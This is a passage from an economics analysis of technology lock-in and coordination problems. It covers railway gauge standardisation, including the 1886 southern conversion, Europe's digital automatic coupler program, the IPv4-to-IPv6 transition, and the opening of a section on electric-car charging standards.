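Once the grid is full, any line can change its gauge at a cost of 10. A line on a border, with three neighbors on each gauge, would have the same number of compatible neighbors after changing, so the change is worthwhile only if the other network is at least 125 lines larger.

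One run ended in a coordination failure in the strict sense, with 176 broad lines and 80 narrow ones. A narrow line on the border would have gained about 7.7 by switching to broad gauge alone, less than the cost of 10, so it stayed narrow. If all 80 had switched together, each would have kept its old partners and added 176 new ones, for a gain of about 14. The broad lines would also have benefited, at no cost to them.

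Puffert then repeated the run with every line's preference shifted by 0.0001 toward narrow gauge. One line that had been almost exactly indifferent now adopted narrow instead of broad. Lines built next to it later did the same, which joined two separate narrow networks. The combined network was large enough to attract all the others, and the whole grid ended up narrow.

Across 1,600 simulation runs, 79 percent ended with a single gauge. In another set of runs, the first line's gauge spread to an average of two-thirds of the lines that followed. When the builders of three-quarters of the lines preferred narrow gauge, about 5 percent of runs still ended with broad gauge everywhere. The final gauge is therefore poor evidence of what most builders wanted.

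These percentages should not be read as odds for North America, because the grid has no cities, mountains or trunk routes, and Puffert chose payoffs that made lines match their neighbors because real lines nearly always had. Making the preferences ten times stronger hardly changed the share of runs that reached a single gauge, but conversion costs mattered much more. When changing gauge was free, every run reached one standard, but when it cost 15 instead of 10, only 47 percent did. Conversion was relatively easy for most American railways because their rails were spiked directly to wooden ties, so workers could pull the spikes and push a rail sideways.

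### Payments, leases and rivals

After 1865, more and more Midwestern grain traveled east by rail, which made breaks in gauge more expensive. The New York Central and the Michigan Central both used Stephenson's gauge, but the Canadian line between them, the Great Western, used 5 feet 6 inches. The two American railroads paid a substantial share of the cost of adding a third rail to the Great Western so that it could carry trains of both gauges.

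The payment also put pressure on the Grand Trunk, which competed with the Great Western for the same traffic. The Grand Trunk tried cars whose wheels could slide to fit a different gauge, but they worked badly, and it began converting its track in 1872.

Common ownership was another solution. If separate companies own the lines on either side of a break in gauge, neither considers what the other would save if the break were removed. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio and so became responsible for both sides. It widened its eastern track by half an inch and narrowed the Ohio track by half an inch, leaving a difference small enough for the same cars to use both. Puffert considers such interregional companies by far the most important means of bringing the gauges together.

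This is largely what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, since companies found it profitable to remove a known inefficiency. They still had to put up with the breaks in gauge for decades and then pay to remove them. Puffert thinks this loss was fairly small and attributes most of it to poor foresight rather than market failure. Many engineers today would prefer a gauge somewhat wider than 4 feet 8½ inches, though they don't expect it would make railways much better. Having several gauges probably did more harm than settling on the wrong one.

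Government railways in Australia did much worse. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then hired a new engineer and changed its plan to 4 feet 8½ inches. By then Victoria had ordered equipment. Fixing the mismatch would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853. The estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, and the governments kept arguing over how to divide it. A state government couldn't buy its neighbor, as a railway company in that position might have done.

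### Two days in 1886

By 1885 the South was the only large region still using a different gauge. At its borders, steam hoists lifted each car so workers could swap the wheel assemblies underneath. The railways needed yards full of spare wheels, and cars on mismatched wheels had to run slowly and could tip on curves. One southern line, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885, equal to 21 percent of its net income.

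A few lines had already left the 5-foot network. The Illinois Central converted its New Orleans route to standard gauge in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. Each conversion made standard gauge more attractive to the remaining companies but also created new breaks of gauge within the South. A company could lose its southern connections if it converted too early, or its northern traffic if it waited too long.

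Most of these companies belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. It had fixed freight rates since 1875 and gave each carrier a share of the traffic on competitive routes. To stop members from cheating, it collected 20 percent of their revenue in advance, audited their accounts and posted agents at stations. At its convention in July 1885 the members agreed to change gauge, and in February 1886 they settled the dates. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge, because standard-gauge cars could run on it.

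Traffic on southern railways stopped on the evening of May 30, 1886. Over the next 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again by the evening of June 1. The share of southern track that standard-gauge cars could use rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, estimates that the gauge change cost at least $1.2 million. It was clearly worthwhile for a railway on the border such as the Cincinnati line, whose share of the cost was about 1.6 times its annual spending on breaks in gauge. The line would have recovered the money in about 19 months even without any new traffic.

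### Where the freight went

Gross used the cartel's detailed monitoring records to follow merchandise on 52 routes from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore to places in Georgia and Alabama. Shippers could send goods by rail all the way, or by steamship to a southern port and then by rail. The sea route avoided the break of gauge, so it provides a comparison for the all-rail route. Changing a car's wheels cost about the same whether the car was going 500 miles or 1,000, so removing that cost should have helped short routes most.

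On the shortest quarter of routes, the railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 percent. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23 to 19 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Gross reports that on a 500-mile route, rail traffic rose by 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent, but these figures are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, his estimates imply a rise of about 69 percent and a fall of about 26 percent. The advantage disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles.

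Total shipments on short routes didn't grow detectably faster than on long ones. Gross calls this a precisely estimated zero, which seems too strong. His standard errors are consistent with traffic on a typical short route having grown by about a quarter more than on a typical long one. The comparison also wouldn't show any growth that the new gauge brought to all routes equally.

The evidence on prices is clearer. Gross compared 468 freight rates on 36 routes shortly before the gauge change and a year later. Nearly all stayed the same, and the few that changed went up. Shippers got faster service for the same money, while the railways kept the savings and took business from steamships.

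### Was the cartel necessary?

Gross's explanation begins with two railways in a line, one at the border and one farther south. If the border railway converts alone, it removes the break for freight going to its own towns, but freight going farther meets a break where the two railways join. If the inland railway converts alone, that freight meets two breaks instead of one. If both convert, there are none. Both converting and neither converting are equilibria if converting costs more than the border railway would gain alone but less than the inland railway would gain from a joint move. The cartel gave the companies a place to agree on the better equilibrium.

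The cartel also let the railways keep the gains. Suppose two rival routes carry a total of 100 tons of freight to the same city. Carrying a ton costs 10, the break of gauge adds 2, and converting a route costs 75. If the rivals compete until price equals cost, they charge 12 before the change and 10 after both have converted. Shippers save 200, but neither route recovers the 75 it spent. If a cartel holds the price at 15, total profits rise by 200, more than the 150 that the two conversions cost. Railways that carried freight over successive parts of a route divided the revenue, so an inland company could get part of the savings made at the border.

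Gross shows that, without collusion, competing routes would not all convert. But one might, because in this example a route that converts while its rival doesn't can charge slightly less than 12, take all the freight and earn nearly 200 for an outlay of 75. Competition might therefore have produced a partial conversion. The Grand Trunk changed its gauge because a competitor had gained an advantage, and the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, which weren't cartel members, converted before the rest of the South.

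In a second version of the model, a railway competes with a steamship line that offers a somewhat different service. Compared with a cartel, competition lowers rates further and increases total shipments by more, though by less than twice as much. According to the model, even the cartel should have cut its rates by a quarter of the savings. Gross suggests it didn't because rate changes needed unanimous agreement and the committee nearly always deadlocked. The steamship companies, which also belonged to the cartel, had no savings to pass on.

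Investors seem to have expected the border railways to profit. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's overall movement. Shares in the Richmond and Danville, which also crossed the border, showed a similar pattern, but those of railways in the interior did not. This fits the idea that the savings arose at the border, but suggests that the cartel did little to share them with companies farther south. Two companies' shares over two months are weak evidence, since other news could have moved their prices.

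We cannot observe what Southern railways would have done without the cartel. It operated for ten years before its members agreed to convert, so a cartel alone was not enough to bring about the change. Other regions had changed gauge through leases, payments and rivalry. Gross thinks the South might have converted eventually without collusion, though perhaps later and less completely. The cartel probably made the change quicker and more orderly, and shippers paid for that through rates that stayed above the competitive level.

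### Europe's screw couplings

European freight workers join wagons by lifting a screw coupling that weighs over 20 kilograms onto the next wagon's hook, tightening it and connecting an air line for the brakes. Transport Journal's *Screw coupling to be phased out* reports that a worker may do this about 300 times in a shift. It gives the number of vehicles involved as 450,000 wagons and 17,000 locomotives and other powered units.

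The United States gave up manual coupling in the nineteenth century. Its railways had used a link and pin, which crushed many workers' hands. The car builders' association chose a standard automatic design in 1887. In 1893 Congress passed a single law for the whole national network, requiring automatic couplers by 1898, a deadline that the Interstate Commerce Commission later extended to 1900. Early versions had a slot for the old link, so converted cars could still be coupled to unconverted ones.

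European railways tried to catch up in the 1960s and 1970s. The international railway organizations of western and eastern Europe developed automatic couplers that could connect with each other, and planned for their members to switch to them at about the same time. The plan required many national railways and their governments to find the money together. The conversion date was repeatedly postponed, and the general conversion never happened.

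The current candidate is the Digital Automatic Coupler, which joins the wagons, the air line, a power line and a data line in one movement. *Towards Digital Rail Freight*, published by Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes how the power and data lines could let the crew test the brakes automatically and confirm that no wagon had come loose. Staff must now test the brakes of every newly formed train, which takes 15 to 45 minutes. Stronger couplings would also allow heavier trains.

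Europe's Rail names infrastructure managers, railway operators and suppliers among those who benefit. However, many wagons belong to leasing companies, which would have to buy couplers and take wagons out of service to fit them. The operators renting the wagons would save labor, and infrastructure managers might gain track capacity. Leasing companies could recover their costs by charging higher rents, but only if operators found the converted wagons more useful, which they wouldn't at first.

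### Why one new coupler is of little use

A coupler works automatically only if the next wagon has one too. If half of all wagons have the new coupler and wagons mix at random, only a quarter of neighboring pairs can connect automatically. Half of all pairs have one new coupler and one old one, and can't connect without an adapter. Functions such as the automatic brake test need an unbroken data line through the whole train. The last column of the table gives the chance that all 30 wagons in a train have the new coupler.

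| Wagons converted | Pairs that connect automatically | Pairs that need an adapter | 30-wagon trains fully equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | almost none |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | almost none |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 4% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 74% |

The owner of the first converted wagon would therefore be worse off, and most of the benefit would arrive near the end of the conversion. The southern railways had a similar problem and solved it by changing everything at once. European planners have considered the same approach, which they call a "big bang".

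Trains whose wagons stay together are easier to convert. A company that shuttles the same 30 wagons between a port and a factory can convert all of them and get the full benefit whatever anyone else does, provided it has a matching locomotive. Hybrid couplers make this more practical because they connect to both the new couplers and the old screw couplers, so one locomotive can pull both converted and ordinary trains. Like other converters, they add some cost, and they do little for wagons that constantly mix with others unless those wagons have hybrid couplers too.

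Nobody knows how much European traffic could convert separately in this way. In *DAC Migration Roadmap Review III*, a report for the European coupler program, Engelmann (2026) says that operators have not supplied the information. Without it, planners can't tell how many wagons would have to change together.

The conversion could go quickly if owners prepared their wagons in advance. Planners want the final installation of the electronics to take about 15 to 30 minutes per wagon. Engelmann also reports more than 1,400 workshops that might do conversions. With one crew at each of 1,400 sites, the final installation would take 80 to 160 working hours for all 450,000 wagons. That is a few weeks, compared with the South's 36 hours, and the preparation would take far longer.

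### Locomotives that don't fit

Locomotives have turned out to be a bigger obstacle than wagons. UNIFE (2026), the European association of railway suppliers, calculates that two hybrid couplers and their electrical equipment add about 2 tonnes to a locomotive. Many locomotives are already close to the legal weight limit. The couplers also take up some of the space that the rules reserve for staff working between vehicles, and their weight at both ends changes how the locomotive runs.

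Crash safety is harder still. The current standard includes a collision at 36 kilometers an hour, but the experts revising it say that current locomotives with the new coupler can't meet a design speed above 20. The EU's railway agency has agreed to allow some locomotives 3 percent more weight, but as of April 2026 the experts had not agreed on a way to make up for the lost crash protection. Locomotives could still be authorized through an exemption, but each country concerned and the European Commission would have to approve it. UNIFE estimates that this route could lead to authorization by March 2028.

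UNIFE also suggests converting the heaviest locomotives last. By then they would no longer need to pull wagons with screw couplings, so they could use the plain automatic coupler and avoid the extra weight of the hybrid. This is sensible, but it depends on everyone else converting first.

Locomotive manufacturers and their customers are also waiting for each other. UNIFE says its members have set aside no money to redesign locomotives for a full conversion, and it wants to see orders first. Buyers can hardly order a locomotive that doesn't exist and might not get permission to run. Engelmann found that manufacturers wouldn't analyze their existing designs without payment, because they saw no business case. DACFIT, a separate EU project studying which vehicles could take the new coupler, had no budget to pay for this analysis and had to rely as far as possible on public information. That information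 suggested that most of the locomotive types it studied would be difficult to convert. The coupler program's managers proposed a European locomotive summit and then a special task force, but the organizations involved preferred to continue in the existing working groups.

This looks like a coordination problem, but the manufacturers may be right that there is no business case. Public money for engineering would help to find out which it is. UNIFE also asks for such money, though its members would receive it.

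### After the German pilot

A German trial of the new coupler ended on June 2, 2026, after six years and €30 million of federal funding. Three railway groups and three wagon leasing companies tested several versions in shunting yards and on international routes (Railway News, *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany*, 2026). Train operators and wagon owners both took part, but because the trial was publicly funded, they did not have to settle how to divide the cost of equipping a whole fleet.

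The next project, Pioneer DAC Train, is meant to test the coupler in ordinary commercial service from 2027. Its budget is about €50 million over three years, roughly half of it from the EU, according to the German wagon owners' magazine PRIMA (2026). The partners plan to fit some 500 couplers to about 250 wagons and 15 locomotives. In September 2026 the German government added nearly €36 million for further trials, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). The wagons may be ready before the locomotives, since commercial service requires full authorization, which UNIFE estimates will come in 2028.

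The equipment is still provisional. Engineers in Berlin fitted a working locomotive with wiring, control units and a mount for a hybrid coupler, then removed the control units for more development. *Hybrid Coupler Integration* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports that the locomotive returned to normal service with a screw coupling until a second round of work, planned for August.

There is no comparable funding for the whole fleet. Engelmann reports that planners have paused that work until the pioneer trains have run, probably between 2027 and 2029. They have also begun to doubt that the whole fleet can be converted at once. Europe's Rail's *17th System Pillar Steering Group Approves Major Technical Specifications and Concepts* (2026) summarizes an argument by Karel van Gils, one of its program managers, for installing stable hardware first and improving the software later. That would spread the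 cost and reduce the risk of installing a flawed design everywhere, but many owners would wait years for the benefits.

### Would the new coupler be worth its cost?

The southern railways could easily see the savings in their own accounts, but Europe has no similar figures. Planners have paused updating the cost-benefit analysis, and Engelmann expects no realistic price for mass-produced couplers until after the pioneer trains. He warns that too high a price could end the program. Bahnblogstelle's *Bundesregierung sieht Potenzial durch DAK* (2026) reports that the German government, when asked about savings in August 2026, saw potential but gave no specific rate.

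Railway News reports industry estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 per wagon, which the companies in the German trial haven't confirmed. At those prices, converting 450,000 wagons would cost between €2.3 billion and €5.4 billion, excluding locomotives. If a coupler lasts 20 years and the interest rate is 5 percent, each wagon would have to save between about €400 and €960 a year to cover its cost. If the savings began only five years after installation and then lasted 20 years, the figures would rise to about €510 and €1,230. Wagons that workers couple and uncouple every day might plausibly save that much, but those that stay in the same train for months might not, although they are easier to convert.

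Demand is uncertain too. EU rail freight volumes fell by 8.7 percent in 2023 and another 0.8 percent in 2024, according to Global Railway Review's *Digital Freight*. Supporters hope faster and cheaper trains will win customers back from road transport. If volumes keep falling, the cost of the investment will be spread over fewer journeys.

European railways are locked in to the screw coupling because no single owner gains by switching alone. It is still unknown whether owners would gain by switching together. If the total savings exceed the cost but wagon owners would still lose money, the remedy is for operators, track companies or governments to pay them, like the payment that funded the Great Western's third rail. A cartel that kept freight rates high would be illegal and would probably drive more customers to trucks. Common ownership would help where one company runs the trains and owns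 the wagons, but wagons cross so many borders and change hands so often that no single owner could capture most of the benefit.

The pioneer trains should provide real figures for maintenance, reliability and time saved. They will provide less evidence about mixed traffic, where the new coupler could save the most labor, because 250 converted wagons among 450,000 will rarely be coupled together unless someone arranges it.

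## Internet addressing: thirty years of moving from IPv4 to IPv6

European railways still lack a final design for their new coupler, whereas engineers published a complete replacement for the Internet's addressing system, IPv6, in 1998. Most networks still can't do without the old system, IPv4.

Each packet of data sent over the Internet carries the addresses of its sender and destination. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. In 1990 the Internet was doubling in size every year, and one popular size of address block looked likely to run out by 1994. Geoff Huston recounts this history in *The IPv6 transition* (2024), published by his employer, APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

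The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the Internet's technical standards, gained time by handing out addresses in blocks that better fit each network's needs. In 1994 it chose IPv6 as the long-term solution. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses and changes little else. It allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, enough for every device to have its own.

A computer that has only IPv4 can't exchange data directly with a server that has only IPv6, because an IPv4 packet has no room for an IPv6 address. Any design with longer addresses would have had this problem. Either one side must run both protocols (dual stack), or a device between them must translate.

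The engineers expected every network to add IPv6 and then switch off IPv4 before IPv4 addresses ran out. But software developers had little reason to support IPv6 until operating systems did, and the makers of operating systems had little reason to support it until Internet providers did. Providers, in turn, saw no software that used it. The makers of operating systems moved first, which left IPv6 computers scattered among IPv4 networks. Automatic tunnels were supposed to connect them, but one kind failed in 20 to 30 percent of attempts and another in about 40 percent, which hurt IPv6's reputation. When the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, hardly anyone was using IPv6.

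### Paying for two systems

Suppose a network's traffic is worth 100 a year. Running IPv4 costs 10 a year, running IPv6 costs 6, and running both costs 16. The table shows what the network earns while everyone else still has IPv4.

| Share of traffic reachable over IPv6 | IPv4 only | Both | IPv6 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 84 | 44 |
| 90% | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| 96% | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| 100% | 90 | 84 | 94 |

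If every network used only IPv6, each would earn 94, and a network that switched back to IPv4 would reach nobody. "Everyone on IPv4" and "everyone on IPv6" are therefore both equilibria, and staying on IPv4 would be a coordination failure in the strict sense. The critical mass is 96 percent, compared with 60 percent in the earlier worked example.

The southern railways crossed a similar gap in 36 hours, but Internet networks can't all change at once. They have to run both protocols for a while, an arrangement called dual stack, and meanwhile a network with only IPv4 earns 6 more than one with both. It also loses nothing by waiting, because it can go straight to IPv6 once the others are ready. This stage is more like a prisoner's dilemma, since each network wants the others to add IPv6 but would rather not pay to add it itself. In *Get Ready for a Mixed World*, slides from a study for ICANN,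 which coordinates Internet names and numbers, Kuerbis and Mueller likewise point out that dual stack puts the cost of the transition on those who deploy IPv6.

Even if the networks move together, the move is worthwhile only if it is quick. Each network pays an extra 6 a year until it can drop IPv4, then saves 4 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the savings cover the extra cost only if the networks can drop IPv4 within about ten and a half years.

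This assumes that running IPv4 costs the same no matter how little traffic it carries. Kuerbis and Mueller say that running both protocols doesn't reduce the demand for IPv4 addresses. Huston disagrees, at least for networks whose customers share IPv4 addresses, because most software uses IPv6 when it can, which leaves more of the shared addresses free.

If half the traffic moves to IPv6 and the cost of IPv4 falls by half, an established network pays 11 for both protocols (5 for IPv4 and 6 for IPv6), still more than the 10 it pays for IPv4 alone. A new network might pay 30 for IPv4 alone, because it has to buy addresses and equipment for sharing them, but only 21 for both. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why Reliance Jio, a newer mobile operator in India, built its network on IPv6 while many older companies continued to earn a return on their IPv4 equipment.

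### Making the old addresses last

Most networks dealt with the shortage through network address translation (NAT). A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the private address with its own public one, assigns the connection a port number and records the match in a table. When the reply arrives at that port, the router uses the table to send it to the laptop. There are about 65,000 port numbers, so many devices can share one address. Internet providers do the same with many households sharing each address.

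A network can install NAT without waiting for anyone else, which is a major advantage over IPv6. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that, with NAT, about 30 billion devices share 3 billion public addresses. Many websites can also share one address, because a browser sends the site's name when it opens a secure connection.

Sharing an address makes it harder to run a server at home or connect two people's computers directly, because a device outside the home can't start a connection to one behind the router. A reader of Huston's 2024 article also pointed out that many people sharing one address can look like a malicious bot, so websites may block them or make them solve puzzles.

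Networks that need more addresses can buy them. Holders in the United States have 44 percent of all allocated IPv4 addresses, or 4.7 per person, while holders in India have 0.03 per person. The registries recorded transfers of about 33 million addresses in 2025, including some from company mergers. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and $45 to $60 at the end of 2021, but the average price fell to about $22 by January 2026, or $2.20 per device when ten devices share an address.

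Huston thinks IPv4 address prices fell partly because large buyers, especially Amazon, had bought what they needed, and partly because traffic was moving from IPv4 to IPv6. The second cause works against the transition, because each network that moves traffic to IPv6 needs fewer IPv4 addresses, which makes them cheaper for those that stay on IPv4.

### The economics of converters

A converter lets users of different technologies work together, usually with some loss. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) argue in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that converters are attractive because nobody has to pay the full cost of switching, the two sides needn't first agree on a standard, and whoever wants the connection can usually build the converter. Another option is to join both systems, as shops do when they accept several payment cards and networks do when they run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side (dual stack). Farrell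 and Simcoe expect a common standard to work better than converters where traffic is heavy and performance matters.

NAT translates between private and public IPv4 addresses rather than between two protocols, so it isn't strictly a converter. But it has the same economic effect, because it makes the shortage of IPv4 addresses easier to tolerate and so weakens the reason to move to IPv6.

A converter can leave users worse off overall, even if it is free. Suppose two people prefer different technologies, and each gets 3 from using the preferred one, 0 from using the other and 5 more from being fully compatible. Once the first has chosen their preferred technology, the second gets 5 by joining and 3 by staying apart. The second therefore joins, and the first gets 8, for a total of 13. With a converter that provides 3 of the 5, staying apart gives the second person 6, so they no longer join.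 The first person also gets 6, and the total falls to 12. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that converters "can actually make matters worse" in this sense, although markets without them are often inefficient too.

*The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) studies converters that help both sides when either one buys them. Old users are already committed to their technology, while new users arrive steadily and choose an incompatible one. Suppose a converter costs 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so postponing the purchase for a year saves 5. If the converter's yearly benefit to old users starts at zero and rises by 1 each year as the new network grows, old users paying for it themselves will buy after five years. But new users would gain just as much in total, so the best time to buy,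 counting both groups' benefits, is after two and a half years.

In Choi's model, if the old network is large enough, new users buy converters as soon as they arrive because they would lose too much by waiting. They keep paying even after their own network becomes the larger one, since the old users they can already reach have no reason to buy converters. This is efficient in the model when the old network is that large, though it may seem unfair. However, the model assumes that newcomers always choose the new technology. A new Internet provider can choose IPv4 with NAT instead, so having to pay to connect to IPv4 users may deter it from adopting IPv6.

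Translators between IPv4 and IPv6 can help either protocol. They let a mobile operator run IPv6 inside its network while its customers still reach old websites, but they also let those websites ignore IPv6 without losing visitors. In the model presented in *Competing Network Technologies* (2009), a set of slides, translators help IPv6 take over only if they preserve at least about 70 percent of the value of a direct connection. *Modeling the Dynamics of Network Technology Adoption and the Role of Converters* (2010) adds that converters can reduce the total number of people who adopt either technology, or keep the market from settling. *The hidden standards war*, an article commissioned by ICANN, predicts that translation and NAT will support a "mixed world" of both protocols for the foreseeable future.

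### Was there any hurry?

Huston attributes the delay to IPv6 being no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4. Its main benefit was protection against a future shortage of addresses. Businesses tend to discount future risks, some more heavily than others, so the industry had "no common sense of urgency". He fitted a straight line to APNIC's measurements of IPv6 adoption from 2020 onward, which reaches 100 percent in late 2045. This projection extends the recent trend and does not account for what networks might decide, but another twenty years would be about twice the longest time the joint move could take and still pay off in the model above.

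Later in the same article, Huston gives a more favorable explanation for the slow adoption of IPv6, which is that most services don't need it. Companies now keep copies of websites and videos close to their users, and software finds a service and checks its identity by name, so an address no longer has to identify a particular device. He asks why unique addresses should be restored if the Internet can do without them for three decades. On this view, NAT and shared servers were the cheaper solution.

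Falling address prices support that reading, since a severe shortage should have pushed them up. But prices reflect only the services people run, not the value of applications that developers never built because NAT would have blocked them. IPv4 is also more complex than it looks. *Google hits 50% IPv6* points out that modern IPv4 networks depend on layers of translation about as complex as the alternatives.

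It isn't clear, then, that networks would have gained from moving to IPv6 together once NAT was available. Nobody in this debate has compared the total cost of the workarounds with the cost of a faster transition. In the model, at least, a twenty-year transition is worse than either a quick one or none at all.

### Half the users, a fraction of the traffic

On March 28, 2026, 50.10 percent of Google's users reached it over native IPv6, meaning without a tunnel. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that this was the first time the figure passed half. The Internet Society, which published the article, averages figures from Google, APNIC, Cloudflare and Facebook and gets 43 percent.

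APNIC estimated in April that 42 percent of Internet users could connect over IPv6. It runs online advertisements that test whether the user's device can fetch something available only over IPv6. It then weights each country's result by the country's estimated number of Internet users, because the advertisements reach some countries more than others on any given day.

A reader of APNIC's article objected that Google's figure of 50 percent leaves out China. If APNIC's estimate for China, 54 percent at the end of 2025, is accurate, including it can't raise the total above 54 percent, let alone to the 65 or 75 percent the reader guessed.

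These figures count people, and IPv6's share of traffic can be very different. IPv6 makes up only 8 percent of the traffic at AMS-IX, a large exchange in Amsterdam where networks pass data to each other. This may be partly because big companies that support IPv6, such as Google, keep copies of popular material inside providers' networks. A video might cross the exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers without crossing it again.

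Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2025), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, recorded about 13 terabytes of traffic over six months at five homes in the Los Angeles area. All five had IPv6, but its share of their traffic ranged from 16 to 84 percent. A single large game download could change a day's figure. At one home, the IPv6 share dropped while the residents were away for spring break, which suggests that people's own activity used IPv6 more than background traffic did. Five homes can't represent the Internet, but they show that a home with IPv6 can still use IPv4 for most of its traffic.

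Adoption varies even more between countries than between homes. According to Ford, it is 73 percent in France and 72 percent in India, but 17 percent in Italy, 10 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Egypt. A shortage of addresses helps explain India's high adoption, where Jio's move prompted other large providers to follow. It can't explain why France is so far ahead of Spain, since France has almost twice as many IPv4 addresses per person. In many countries, a few large providers serve most customers, so the national figure can depend heavily on their decisions.

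### Websites that are only partly ready

Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann also tested the 100,000 most popular websites by loading pages in a real browser and following as many as five links. Of the 82,326 sites they could reach in April 2025, 57.6 percent supported only IPv4. Another 29.9 percent served their main page over IPv6 but needed IPv4 for other content, such as images, scripts or advertisements. Only 12.5 percent worked fully over IPv6.

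A site's owner often can't fix this alone. If a page uses ten outside services and each has a 90 percent chance of supporting IPv6, the whole page has a 35 percent chance of working without IPv4. Of the IPv4-only services that at least 100 sites depended on, over 60 percent were for advertising. Some owners are responsible for the problem themselves, though. National Geographic's main site supported IPv6 but loaded its images from another of its own addresses that didn't.

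If the 500 most widely used outside services added IPv6, over a quarter of the partly ready sites would become fully ready, raising the share of fully ready sites from 12.5 to about 20 percent. For all the partly ready sites to become fully ready, nearly 16,000 services would have to add IPv6.

A hosting company can turn on IPv6 for many sites at once. In their 2026 update, Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann compare two Amazon services that both gained IPv6 in 2016. Amazon turned it on automatically for its content delivery service, and 71 percent of that service's addresses now support it. Customers of its storage service had to change their web addresses to get IPv6, and only 0.4 percent are ready. Differences between the two services' customers may explain some of this gap. But the researchers also compared hosting companies by looking at customers who used two of them, and still found large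 differences between the companies. APNIC itself had IPv6 on the sites it hosted with Cloudflare and only IPv4 on those it hosted with Amazon.

Most site owners therefore don't seem to object to IPv6, but they gain so little from it that even a small amount of work puts them off. A better default can remove that work, so nobody has to persuade them.

### What mandates achieved

Governments can order their own agencies to adopt IPv6. Singh's *The Web Looks IPv6-Ready Until You Look Beneath the Surface* covers 8,500 websites in 28 countries and reports that 76 percent of government sites had IPv6 at their main addresses, more than in any other category. India required its agencies to adopt IPv6 by 2012, and 93 percent of its government sites now have it. Australia, which also had a government-wide plan, reached 87 percent.

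Viet Nam and the United States also missed their targets. Viet Nam aimed to have at least 90 percent of its government portals on IPv6 by the end of 2024 but has reached 42 percent. The United States aimed to have 80 percent of federal systems using only IPv6 by fiscal year 2025, but Singh found that just 37 percent of US government sites supported IPv6 at all, which is much easier than using only IPv6.

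Mandates for government websites also do little for the rest of the network. In Egypt, 96 percent of government sites have IPv6, but only 4 percent of users do. In France and Germany, fewer than half of the outside services that government pages depend on support IPv6. Across all the sites Singh studied, 67 percent of main addresses had IPv6, compared with 47 percent of outside services.

### A temporary charge

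*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to move a whole population off an inferior technology. An authority charges everyone the same percentage of their earnings, whichever technology they use, and later removes the charge. The paper mentions IPv6 as an example of lock-in but doesn't model it specifically.

In their model, a technology's payoff rises with its share of users, and the old technology has an extra cost. If that cost is 0.04, everyone earns 0.96 when all use the old technology and 1 when all use the new one. The new technology becomes the better choice once slightly more than 48 percent use it. People usually pick whichever technology earns more, but they sometimes try the other, especially when the difference in earnings is small.

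The charge shrinks that difference, so more people experiment. Each person who tries the new technology makes it more attractive to others. The old technology's share falls gradually to a tipping point at 69 percent, then drops abruptly to 15 percent. When the authority removes the charge, people again pay close attention to their earnings, and nearly all of them settle on the new technology because most others already use it.

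With these payoffs, the charge would have to take about 52 percent of everyone's earnings if 1 percent of people use the new technology at the start, or about 31 percent if 5 percent do. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the method works in their model, even with some disturbances, but they leave laboratory and field tests to others.

It also works only because the new technology is the better choice when users are evenly divided, which isn't true of IPv6 alone. In the table above, a network that chose IPv6 alone when half its traffic was reachable over IPv6 would earn 44 instead of 90, so encouraging networks to experiment would send them back to IPv4.

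A temporary charge on networks without IPv6 suits this case better. If the charge were 7 a year, a network with only IPv4 would earn 83, slightly less than the 84 from running both. Every network would add IPv6, and then each could drop IPv4 and earn 94. The charge could then end without networks going back to IPv4. But it would have to cover about 90 percent of the world's traffic, because networks would keep IPv4 if more than 10 percent of their traffic still depended on it.

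No government has that reach, though a large company can at least impose a charge across borders. Amazon began charging its cloud customers for IPv4 addresses after announcing the change in 2023. Customers can reduce the bill by moving to IPv6, but also by sharing IPv4 addresses.

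## Electric-car charging: rival plugs and duplicated networks

In the early years of the American electric-car market, carmakers backed three incompatible fast-charging standards and built separate stations for each, although a station can carry two kinds of plug. Most of the industry has since agreed on Tesla's plug. The rivalry clearly inconvenienced drivers, whose cars could use only some of the chargers, but it also gave carmakers a reason to build fast chargers when few other companies would.

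### Three plugs

Drivers can charge an electric car overnight from an ordinary socket, or in four to six hours from a more powerful charger like those at many workplaces. Both are too slow for a stop on a long journey. A fast charger supplies direct current and can add 80 percent of a full charge in half an hour. Carmakers agreed on a standard for the slower chargers but not for the fast ones, which differed in plug shape and in the electronic messages between car and charger.

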